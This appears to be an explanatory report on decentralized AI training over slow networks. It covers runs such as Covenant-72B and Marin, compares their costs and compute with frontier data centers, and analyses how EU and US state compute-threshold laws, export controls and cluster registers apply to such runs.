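This arrangement works only while people want to buy the token. TAO Daily's *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap* reports that Covenant-72B's participants had little room to improve their systems, given token prices and the cost of B200s. Covenant AI then left the network, and BlockEden.xyz estimates that $900 million of value disappeared within 12 hours.

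### Three different kinds of saving

People who say that AI training is getting cheaper may mean that networking costs less, that each operation costs less, or that a model of a given ability needs fewer operations. Slow-network training can reduce only the networking cost, which saves at most about 15%.

Better chips make operations cheaper for data centers and scattered participants alike, so they don't change the cost ratio. According to Epoch AI research described in ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*, performance per chip has been growing by a factor of 1.6 a year. New chips also cost more, so performance per dollar grows more slowly, by about 30% a year in a 2024 Epoch AI estimate. Rental prices don't always fall, however. In 2026, the price of renting a B200 rose by 20% to 40% in three months.

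Better training methods and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that this amount halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The current rate may differ, but if the eight-month rate continued, matching LLaMA-2-70B would have taken about a sixteenth of its compute by the time Covenant-72B came out 32 months later. Covenant-72B used more than half as much compute as LLaMA-2-70B and scored slightly lower. Better methods and data might therefore have saved much more than using a slow network could.

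The price of using AI models, charged per token (a piece of text, not a unit of cryptocurrency), fell in 2026. Phillips attributes the drop to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which makes training cheaper.

### What frontier runs cost

Frontier training costs have kept rising because companies increase their compute faster than its price falls. Spheron cites Stanford's estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Gemini Ultra $191 million. Both models were announced in 2023. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that the cost of the largest runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. A March 2026 post by BlockEden.xyz quotes Anthropic's chief executive as putting single runs at close to $1 billion, a figure that is secondhand but fits the trend.

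The cost of owning a data center gives another estimate. Epoch AI calculates that a gigawatt site could train a model with about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, which would take roughly 100 days. Owning the site costs $8.5 billion a year, so those 100 days cost $2.3 billion.

At Covenant-72B's cost per operation, the same amount of training would cost $12 billion to $24 billion, or five to ten times as much. Renting the hardware by the hour instead of owning it explains a factor of three or four. Much of the rest comes from paying for unused updates, and from Epoch AI's assumption that the gigawatt site uses 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster than the usual 16-bit arithmetic. Any compute penalty would raise the cost further. Matching the number of GPUs at a gigawatt site would take more than 50,000 participants with eight GPUs each, far more than anyone has tested.

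## Who could train a frontier model this way

Supporters of training over slow networks hope it will let many more groups build frontier models, the most capable models of their time. For that to happen, five things have to be true.

1. Slow connections no longer rule out large runs.
2. Enough chips exist outside the largest AI companies.
3. Someone can bring those chips together for one run.
4. The compute penalty is affordable.
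5. The frontier doesn't move away faster than these runs grow.

Slow connections look like the smallest of these obstacles. In August 2026, Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford University, started training a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters in an ordinary cluster. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) puts the planned compute at 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, on 792 Blackwell GPUs over about three months. Covenant-72B, which was trained over the internet, used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, with updates from about 135 Blackwell GPUs on average and about three months of training rounds. Marin's run has 5.6 times the compute and 5.9 times the GPUs, so each GPU does about the same amount of work in both, and the internet run mainly lacked GPUs. The comparison is slightly unfair to Marin, because mixture-of-experts models are harder to run efficiently and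 the figure of 135 GPUs leaves out participants whose updates weren't used.

### How far behind the internet runs are

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest pre-training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, about 1,000 times less than the largest data center models, such as xAI's Grok 4. But the compute used in internet runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold a year at the frontier. The gap was therefore shrinking by a factor of four each year and would close in five and a half years if both trends continued.

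Epoch AI doubts that they will continue. It used two comparisons to estimate how large an internet training run could get. Folding@home, which simulates proteins, is the largest volunteer computing project so far. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 2 × 10²⁵ operations over 100 days, which is similar to the compute used to train GPT-4. Bitcoin's network uses about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy roughly a one-gigawatt AI data center, which could train a model with about 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

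Both comparisons are generous. Folding@home's peak was brief, while a training run would need that speed for more than three months. Bitcoin's machines can't train models at all, so the comparison only shows how much money a paid network has attracted.

Epoch AI concluded that internet runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000, and that growth could continue at the current pace for three to six years. But at 20-fold a year, they would grow by a factor of 50 in only 1.3 years and 5,000 in 2.8. In those 2.8 years, a frontier that grows fivefold a year would reach about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. Frontier runs would then still be about 16 times larger than internet runs at the Bitcoin-sized limit, unless better chips had raised that limit.

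Growth since then has been much slower than 20-fold. Covenant-72B, announced in March 2026, used 1.7 times as much compute as Consilience, and the later runs by Pluralis, Macrocosmos and Teutonic used far less than Covenant-72B. Growth at the frontier is harder to track because companies rarely publish their training compute. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the frontier kept growing fivefold a year, it is now around 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, and the gap has widened to a factor of about 5,000.

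Data centers have grown too. Epoch AI measures them in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. In December 2025, the largest sites had about 300,000. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes xAI's Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data center in November, and xAI planned to expand it to about 1.4 million during 2026. The GPUs that contributed to an average training round of Covenant-72B were equal to about 310 H100s.

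### Whether enough chips are available

Many AI chips are outside the frontier companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were operating at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million of these. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier divisions of Google and Meta together probably had less than half of the total.

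A training run the size of Grok 4's would need only a small part of the rest. About 200,000 H100s, just over 1% of the world's operating total, could do it in 100 days if they reached 30% of their specified speed.

But most of those chips are already used to recommend videos and advertisements, generate images, run open models and serve cloud customers. A training network would have to outbid these users while also bidding against the frontier companies. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's older Colossus 1 site, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

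The frontier companies' share is also growing. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total tripled that year. If OpenAI and Anthropic both kept up that pace from a combined share of 20%, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five, according to a projection that Epoch AI describes as naive. Still, it suggests that an internet project may find fewer chips to rent later in the decade.

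### Whether anyone can pool them

Each participant in Covenant-72B needed eight B200s, equal to about 18 H100s, and the run used updates from 17 participants at a time. A run the size of Grok 4 would take almost 11,000 such participants, before any compute penalty. Using gaming GPUs instead would take about 1.2 million RTX 4090s running day and night for 100 days.

Nobody knows the compute penalty for 10,000 replicas. For 20 replicas, a factor of about 2 is a reasonable guess based on the small-scale tests. At that penalty, 20 participants with about 20,000 H100s each could match Grok 4's training run. Many cloud companies and some governments could assemble a cluster that large. Slow-network training therefore helps a small coalition of medium-sized owners much more than thousands of individuals.

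Reinforcement learning makes pooling easier, because the machines that generate attempts don't exchange gradients. Epoch AI expects much of the compute in a very large run to go to generating attempts and synthetic training text instead of pre-training. A group with one good cluster for training could add scattered machines for generation. It would still need enough compute for pre-training, or someone else's open model to start from.

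### What large companies already do

GPT-4.5, Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are among the models trained on more than one cluster, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Lockwood writes in notes on the subject that Google trained an earlier Gemini model by putting one replica on each group of 4,096 chips and using data parallelism between the groups, both within and between data centers.

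Electricity is a major reason that clusters of 100,000 or more accelerators are outgrowing single data centers, according to *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026). Shilov also reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to connect data centers. Microsoft has built a network between its data centers that carries up to 400 Tb/s, according to a 2025 speech that Lockwood quotes. That is more than three million times the upload speed of a Covenant-72B participant.

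With links like these, a company may not need DiLoCo. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 GPUs in one data center, and then on the same number split evenly between Chicago, Illinois, and Ashburn, Virginia. The sites are about 1,000 kilometers apart, and a message took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip. Training across both sites ran at more than 96% of the single-site speed.

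NVIDIA did this with ordinary data parallelism, arranged in three stages.

1. The GPUs at each site add up their gradients, so that each GPU ends up with the total for one slice.
2. Each GPU exchanges its slice with the other site.
3. The GPUs at each site share the finished slices with one another.

Each site therefore sends one summed gradient per step, about 11 trillion bits at 32 bits per number, instead of one for every replica. The GPUs send it in pieces while they are still computing. Because the sites exchange full gradients at every step, the method itself requires no extra compute. The test doesn't show how the method would work on a slow link, because NVIDIA published the connection's delay but not its bandwidth.

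Large companies can still benefit from exchanging data less often. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) explains that when every chip has to wait for all the others, one that is 10% slower makes the whole run 10% slower. It describes a run at ByteDance in which slow chips gradually cut the share of theoretical computing speed that the GPUs achieved from 40% to 30%. In a cluster of a million GPUs, the same loss would be equivalent to leaving 250,000 idle. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo addresses this problem, and Douillard says it can also put unused and older chips to work.

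These methods may not narrow the gap between small groups and large companies. Suppose that eight sites can train together with a compute penalty of 1.25, so that the combined run is worth 6.4 single-site runs. Eight owners with 1,000 GPUs apiece would together have the equivalent of 6,400 GPUs at one site, and a company with eight sites of 300,000 would have the equivalent of 1.9 million. Both gain by the same factor, so the company is still 300 times ahead. Groups without fast fiber do gain the ability to combine sites, which large companies already had, but each further improvement gives the companies far more additional usable computing.

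### Smaller builders

A laboratory that rents several small clusters is an obvious user of these methods. Fortune (2024) reported that Prime Intellect started with this idea and built a platform that gathers surplus computing from different suppliers. But such a laboratory can also give each cluster a separate job. According to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026), Marin wrote its own scheduler to use computing anywhere in the world. Experiments, data preparation and the training of smaller models can happen on different clusters without exchanging gradients. Joining clusters is worthwhile only when the largest one is too small for the main run.

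Universities have so far gone further with donated clusters. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the GPUs for Marin's large run came from the foundation of Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, and his wife Lori. That gift supports a run with more than five times the compute of Covenant-72B. Few projects will receive a gift of that size, and a project that depends on one can't plan its next run with much confidence.

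States have more money and can build their own sites. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes work on pre-training a model with about a trillion parameters on shared public machines in the European Union. Twenty public clusters of 20,000 H100s each would match the coalition described above. Governments could connect them with dedicated fiber and wouldn't have to deal with anonymous cheaters, but they would have to agree on who gets the machines and when.

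The same methods could help a country that can't build the largest sites. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, in northern China, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. About 14 such sites would match it, before counting any efficiency lost by splitting the training across them. Published tests have used that many replicas, at least on small models. Still, only a company or government able to build 14 large data centers could do this.

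Paid networks can grow quickly when their tokens are worth a lot. After Covenant-72B came out, Bittensor's token rose from $180 to more than $332, and the market value of the subnet that ran the training passed $550 million, according to BlockEden.xyz (2026). But a project can't spend its market value, and a run the size of Grok 4 would cost $2 billion to $4 billion at Covenant-72B's estimated cost per operation.

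Volunteers are the furthest from being able to train a frontier model. The Pluralis-8B training run processed about 170,000 tokens per second, which took roughly 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Matching the compute used to train Grok 4 in 100 days would require about 6,600 times that speed. Avraham and colleagues recorded 669 arrivals and 607 departures during the run, but it maintained its speed. In separate tests with one-billion-parameter models, training suffered only when fewer than about 85% of machines took part in averaging. Volunteer turnover is therefore manageable at this scale, but recruiting a million volunteers is a separate problem.

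### The case for decentralized training

Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* makes the case for decentralized training by answering four objections: connections are too slow, home computers are too small, training this way costs too much, and no network could grow large enough. Pluralis expected progress on the first two, and its own pipeline runs have since shown that it was right.

Pluralis argues that the cost of training matters less than the quality of the best model a system can produce. Users switch easily between models, so the best one wins most of the market and can earn back a high training cost. A network that assembles more computing power than any company could therefore win even if it used that power less efficiently. This argument is reasonable, but it holds only if the network actually has more computing power.

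Pluralis's evidence for that is Bitcoin, whose machines used an average of about 17 gigawatts in 2022. Pluralis called this two orders of magnitude more than the largest pools any one company controlled. That comparison is now out of date. OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and expected to have at least ten in 2027.

Comparing Bitcoin and AI by electricity use also overstates what AI could achieve by following Bitcoin's example. According to figures in Epoch AI's Bitcoin comparison, mining equipment costs about $2 million per megawatt, while an AI data center costs roughly 15 times as much. The money that bought 17 gigawatts of mining machines would therefore buy about one gigawatt of AI chips. Miners also earn coins as they work, whereas a half-trained model brings in no revenue.

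Under Pluralis's plan, participants would contribute computing in return for a share of the model's income. Each participant holds only part of the model, and Pluralis is working on ways to stop anyone from extracting the rest. If users can reach the model only through the network, the participants can charge for access. No run has yet tested whether such a model would earn enough to attract the computing needed to train a frontier model.

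Covenant AI's Covenant-72B shows that strangers can train a useful large model together. But it used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute, so it can't show that they could train a frontier one. Lidin and colleagues, reporting on the run, write that pooling computers this way "lowers the barrier to entry" for large models. In TAO Daily's *Const and Sam Dare Discusses Covenant-72B Launch at Covenant AI's TGIF*, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, rejects the assumption that frontier AI requires huge data centers.

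The investor Jake Brukhman goes further in *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), describing decentralized networks as a third competitor to the United States and China that is closing the gap faster than either. The growth rates up to 2025 fit that description, but the 2026 training runs don't.

Most of these advocates have money at stake. Brukhman's firm, CoinFund, invested in Pluralis (Brukhman, Braathen and Sharma, *Our Investment in Pluralis*) and also backed Prime Intellect. Pluralis raised $7.6 million from investors who also received rights to any cryptocurrency the company issues, according to Fortune (2025). Nous Research took money from Paradigm, an investor in cryptocurrency companies, and hadn't decided whether to issue its own token when Fortune (2025) reported the deal. Timing can matter too. BlockEden.xyz points out that Teutonic's promised trillion-parameter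 run would have coincided with a regulator's review of an investment fund based on Bittensor's token.

### The case against

Epoch AI expects internet training to work at much larger scales than today, but thinks decentralized projects are unlikely to gather enough compute to train a frontier model this decade. The largest companies will probably keep to their own data centers, so the companies training this way would be smaller ones that have to find computing elsewhere. Several developers of slow-network methods, including Douillard, Ryabinin and Belilovsky, commented on the analysis before Epoch AI published it.

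Jack Clark, who has followed these runs for years in a newsletter, also stresses both the fast growth and the thousandfold gap in *Import AI 439* (Clark 2026). After Covenant-72B came out, Clark called it "a meaningful win" and a challenge to the political economy of AI. Because Clark co-founded Anthropic, which a successful challenge would hurt, the praise is more notable than the doubts.

The skeptics also rely on extrapolation, which is their weak point. A government program, a rich donor or a collapse in chip rental prices could change the available compute within a year. The technical results don't rule out a large run by 20 well-equipped participants. But none of these events would stop the frontier companies from advancing, and a crash in rental prices would make computing cheaper for them as well.

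### What compute doesn't buy

Even a group with enough chips could fall well short of the frontier. In 2024, Google had more computing power than OpenAI or Anthropic, but Patel and colleagues judged that its models were behind theirs because Google was still catching up in synthetic data, reinforcement learning and model architecture. At the end of 2025, Meta owned more AI computing power than OpenAI rented, but it was also spending heavily to catch up.

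Marin's preparations show some of the other work involved. The team grew from one full-time employee to ten in about a year. It built a system for selecting and mixing training data, and trained a series of smaller models to predict how the large one would behave. According to Huxiu, these tests used about 1% of the final run's compute and exposed a fault that might have made training diverge. The team also practiced post-training, which turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, on a separate 67-billion-parameter model.

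Internet projects have tended to put less work into their training data. Covenant-72B was trained entirely on general web text until its short final phase, while Marin's 18 trillion tokens include code, scientific text and examples of AI agents at work. More volunteers wouldn't have closed that gap, because someone has to collect, filter and test the data.

Pipelines over the internet are also badly suited to serving a frontier model to users. Every token has to pass through all the stages before the next one can start. If each hop takes 50 milliseconds, a model split into seven stages writes at most about three tokens per second in any one conversation. Compressing the messages doesn't help, because the delay comes from distance. Whoever serves the finished model will probably want complete copies in data centers. That works for a model with open weights, but it conflicts with Pluralis's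 plan to keep the weights divided among participants.

### Strong open models behind the frontier

Training a good open model that lags behind the frontier is a much easier goal, and the one Epoch AI considers realistic. A run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the Folding@home figure, would need about 40 times Covenant-72B's compute. If their compute grew 20-fold a year, internet projects would reach that scale in about 15 months. Training methods also keep improving, so a new model trained with GPT-4's compute should be considerably better than GPT-4.

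So far, models trained over slow networks have lagged far behind the frontier. Covenant-72B roughly matched LLaMA-2-70B, which came out 32 months earlier. An estimate on Own Your Mind, a small website, puts Covenant-72B only 18 to 24 months behind the frontier, but it is based on a comparison with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, both from 2024, and the frontier had moved well beyond those models by March 2026. After Consilience, Nous Research described its change of plan as a move "from provability to performance".

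An internet-trained model also has to compete with open models trained in ordinary data centers. DeepSeek and other companies already release models not far behind the frontier, which anyone can download. For now, the better reason to develop internet training is to have a fallback if companies stop publishing their models or donors stop giving away GPUs. A group that knows how to train over ordinary connections could then still make new open models, though weaker ones.

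## What it means for rules based on training compute

Governments that want to regulate the most capable AI models need a way to identify them, preferably before training ends. Many have chosen training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that compute is a rough proxy for what a model can do, so a threshold can pick out the models that may need closer attention. Developers can also calculate training compute in advance.

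Large amounts of compute are also easy to notice, because few companies can afford a frontier cluster and the sites are enormous. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes multi-gigawatt data centers as half the size of Manhattan.

Training over slow networks hardly affects how well compute works as a proxy for a model's capability, because a scattered run needs at least as many operations as a data center run to produce an equally good model. If it needs twice as many, a scattered run of 10²⁵ operations produces a model about as good as one from a data center run of 5 × 10²⁴, so the same threshold is slightly stricter for the scattered run. It is unclear whether governments would still notice the run and know whom to hold responsible.

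### What the current laws cover

Some duties apply to any developer whose training run passes a certain number of operations, and others apply only to developers above a certain revenue. Governments can also control the hardware, by limiting chip exports or keeping a register of large clusters, and only these hardware rules depend much on where training happens.

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. Covenant-72B (4.8 × 10²³) and Consilience (2.9 × 10²³) are above that threshold, and INTELLECT-1 (6 × 10²²) is below it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the provider of such a model must document it, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. Providers of open-source models can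 skip most of the documentation, but not if they charge for access, as Pluralis plans to do.

The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The provider must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, even if the model is open source. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of foreseeing that a run will exceed the threshold. Providers can contest the presumption with evidence such as benchmark results, which might help if a run spread over a slow network produced a weaker model than its compute suggests.

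The threshold may soon cover many ordinary models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission hadn't committed to updating it.

California, New York and Illinois use a higher threshold and add a revenue test. *California SB 53* (2025), AGORA's unofficial copy of the California law, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a general model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, use the same compute and revenue thresholds. The New York and Illinois laws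 take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, report serious safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers have to publish and follow a plan for managing that risk. The fines for breaking these rules apply only to large developers.

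The table shows how these laws apply to Covenant-72B and to a hypothetical open-participation training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations, whose organizers give the model away and earn nothing.

| Rule | Threshold | Covenant-72B | Future open run |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ operations | Applies, with open-source exemptions if it qualifies | Applies |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ operations | Doesn't apply | Applies unless the provider rebuts the presumption |
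| Three US states, frontier developer | 10²⁶ operations | Doesn't apply | Applies, but without fines |
| Three US states, large frontier developer | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

These laws still apply when a training run is spread over many places. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the EU act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, so a single participant's server there might be enough. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the state laws apply to any developer whose models are available to users in those states.

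So the future run escapes the heaviest state duties because it has no revenue, not because of its slow network. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), New York's legislature first wanted to cover developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, because most AI developers don't yet have much revenue. At Covenant-72B's estimated cost per operation, the future run would cost roughly $0.8 billion to $1.6 billion, well above that limit. But the participants would have spent most of that money, so lawmakers using a spending test would still have to decide whose spending counts.

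### Who the developer is

Covenant AI is fairly clearly the party responsible for Covenant-72B, because it wrote the software, started the run and announced the model. The state laws include anyone who "initiates" training, and the EU guidelines usually treat the coordinator of a consortium, or the consortium itself, as the provider. Hosting the model file doesn't make a website the provider.

A training run without a company in charge is harder to regulate. New York and Illinois define a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", which could describe dozens of strangers who train a model together. California's chapter on frontier AI doesn't define the word. But even if the group is legally the developer, someone has to do what the law requires. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident once they learn of it. A volunteer who only supplies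 a GPU has no way to investigate an incident and may not hear about it in time.

The organizer can also leave, as Covenant AI did soon after its run, and other participants took over the subnet. If that happened halfway through a run above the threshold, the company that started the run would no longer control it, and the people who finished it might never have met.

The revenue test is also hard to apply when the participants are companies. In the previous section's coalition, 20 owners have 20,000 H100s each. If each owner rented out its cluster all year at $2.74 per GPU-hour, it would earn about $480 million, just under the limit, while the whole group would earn $9.6 billion. The test counts affiliates' revenue, but affiliates are companies under common control, and these owners are controlled separately. The definitions leave open whether a group "acting in concert" has to add up its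 members' revenue.

The laws also have gaps for public projects. New York exempts colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models, but an academic training run could also include universities elsewhere. New York and Illinois define "person" to cover nongovernmental organizations, so a coalition of government clusters would probably fall outside both definitions.

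Some of the duties also conflict with open participation. The EU requires strong cybersecurity for models with systemic risk, and the state laws require large developers to describe how they protect unreleased parameters. In a run like Covenant-72B, every participant has a full copy of the unfinished model. A pipeline would help, because each volunteer would hold only some of the layers.

Counting the operations is a smaller problem. The EU guidelines allow estimates to be off by up to 30%, and Covenant-72B's token count is uncertain by about 10%. But the run's validator left out almost a third of the updates participants submitted, and it's unclear whether the computing behind them counts. The guidelines include the computing used to generate synthetic data that is later discarded but exclude failed experiments, and rejected updates could arguably be treated like either. For a run near a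 threshold, that choice could decide whether the law applies.

### Export controls and cluster registers

Export controls restrict who can buy advanced chips but don't require training to happen in one place, so slow-network methods weaken them less than one might expect. Kryś, Sharma and Egan argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that these methods change how developers can use chips but don't reduce the number they need. A compute penalty raises that number. A country with half the chips it wants can't make up the difference by connecting the chips it has over slower links.

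A government limit on fast networking between servers is less effective if models can be trained without it. Kryś and colleagues suggest considering limits on networking speed inside a server and on memory speed instead, because every participant in a training run still needs both to be fast.

Rules about clusters depend much more on where the computers are. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on very large computing clusters. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes the threshold as 100 Gb/s networking and a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second in a single data center. A participant in the Covenant-72B training run had less than a five-thousandth of that capacity and was connected to the others at about a thousandth of that network speed.

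Some researchers have proposed much lower limits. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes an international agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025. It would ban pre-training above 10²⁴ operations, monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and require registration of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Under these rules, Covenant-72B would be legal but monitored, and each participant would have to register, because their eight B200s have about as much computing power as 18 H100s. Marin's open academic run, at 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, would be illegal.

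Low limits also mean far more sites to watch. At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips had the computing power of about 16 million H100s, enough for at most 160 clusters of 100,000 H100s or a million clusters of 16. Most chips are in large sites, so the real number of small clusters is much lower, but inspecting even a fraction of a million sites would be much harder than watching 160. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that even modest progress in distributed training could force inspectors to monitor small clusters, which would be very invasive.

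### Will these methods undermine the rules?

Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses a simulation to argue that a well-funded developer could exceed existing and proposed training-compute thresholds without a cluster large enough to need registration, though the cost would rise steeply with the size of the run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises the possibility that frontier runs will stop being physically detectable within a decade if distributed training keeps growing.

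The simulation is a reason to take the problem seriously, but it relies on untested assumptions. It assumes, based on Covenant-72B, that compressing updates about 150-fold reduces a run's efficiency by only 1%. No one trained a matching model in a data center, so the actual reduction is unknown. The largest simulated runs also use many more replicas than anyone has tested with a large model. Rahman describes the extrapolations as mostly pessimistic about performance, but with that many replicas the penalty could be far higher or lower than any current estimate.

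Kryś and colleagues also worry that a run could be hard to shut down. If participants coordinate directly with one another, a regulator has no single place to intervene. However, they note that no training network had become fully decentralized by mid-2025, and the larger runs since then weren't fully decentralized either. Covenant-72B depended on one main validator and one storage company, and Pluralis-8B depended on Pluralis, so a government that wanted to stop either run would have known whom to contact.

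Epoch AI is less worried about the largest companies. Even if they split a training run across several sites, those sites are still large data centers joined by dedicated fiber, and governments can track them. But training over the internet limits how much this tracking can achieve, because some models will be trained elsewhere. Epoch AI expects these models to stay behind the frontier this decade.

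But the thresholds don't rise as the best models use more compute. A training run would need only 21 times Covenant-72B's compute to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold and about 200 times to reach the states' threshold, while Grok 4 used about 1,000 times as much. Open runs could therefore cross a legal threshold long before they catch up with the best models.

Such a run would probably be easy to find, because it has to recruit participants in public, and runs that pay in tokens keep records on a public blockchain. An open run is therefore very different from the secret project in Rahman's simulation, and the more urgent problem is deciding who is responsible for it.

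Some critics think compute was a poor basis for regulation anyway. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* accepts the 2023 threshold as a first draft, good enough to get a few large companies talking to the government, but not as a basis for rules that impose costs on developers. Mueller argues that governing AI compute would require total control of distributed computing, which is unrealistic at best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats this as the strongest skeptical position. The objection is strong against a rule meant to catch every training run, but it matters less for disclosure laws, which can be useful even if they cover only the largest developers.

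### Proposed responses

The easiest response is to make the law clearer. Legislators could require every run above a threshold to name a responsible coordinator, and the EU guidelines already take a similar approach to consortia. California could consider this early, because its Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, taking into account whether outsiders can verify who is covered. But a volunteer project may find nobody willing to accept the liability, and legal advice is expensive for a group without income.

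A spending test could cover large training runs that earn no revenue. It would also cover donated and academic projects, which revenue tests are meant to exempt. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but added that their models might need new legislation later.

Rahman recommends registering clusters by their total memory as well as their computing power, because memory limits the size of the model each participant can help train. Rahman also recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting and protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblowing intrudes least on privacy, since it doesn't require anyone to monitor computers used for other purposes. But it suits a company better than a network of strangers, and the protections in California and Illinois cover only employees.

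Registers and chip tracking affect many more people. A memory limit could cover university laboratories, hospitals and small companies that never train a large language model. A register that included gaming GPUs would list many private homes.

Kryś and colleagues recommend that cloud companies verify their customers' identities, monitor workloads and share information, because a single company may see only part of a training run. Customers would have to trust these companies and the government with details of confidential research. The same paper lists privacy among the benefits of decentralized training, since hospitals or carmakers, for example, could train a model together without handing over their data. Close monitoring of the computers involved could make such organizations less willing to take part.

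Governments can also wait to act until the risk is larger. Kryś and colleagues think intervention may be unnecessary if decentralized models stay well behind the frontier and defenses against misuse improve in the meantime. They suggest judging these models by how much risk they add beyond what is already available. By that standard, Covenant-72B adds very little risk, because anyone could already download better open models.

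Rules can also apply to the use of a model, wherever it was trained. Serving a large model to many users still takes data center hardware, and regulators can find and penalize the companies that provide it. In the EU, a company that builds a model into its own product also has legal duties. Regulating use leaves researchers free to train openly, but it comes too late for risks that arise during training, and regulators can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.
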